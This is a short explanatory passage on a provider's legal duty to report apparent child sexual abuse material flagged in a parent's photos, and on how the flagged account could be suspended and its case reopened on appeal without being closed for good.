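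US law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes reports to the police. The user can't prevent this by withholding consent. Sending a flagged picture to an independent reviewer could be a crime, so a parent shouldn't attach it to an appeal, and only people with legal authority to handle such images should look at it. A second automated check might catch some mistakes before a report goes out. Vetting might help a children's clinic whose staff photograph patients every day, but not a parent who photographs a sick child.

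But the reporting duty doesn't require the provider to close an account permanently. The provider could make the report, suspend the account and preserve its contents while the police investigate. It could also let the parent recover unrelated email and photos under supervision. If the police or the child's doctor then supplied evidence that the reviewers hadn't seen, a different reviewer would have to reopen the case and explain any decision to keep the account closed.
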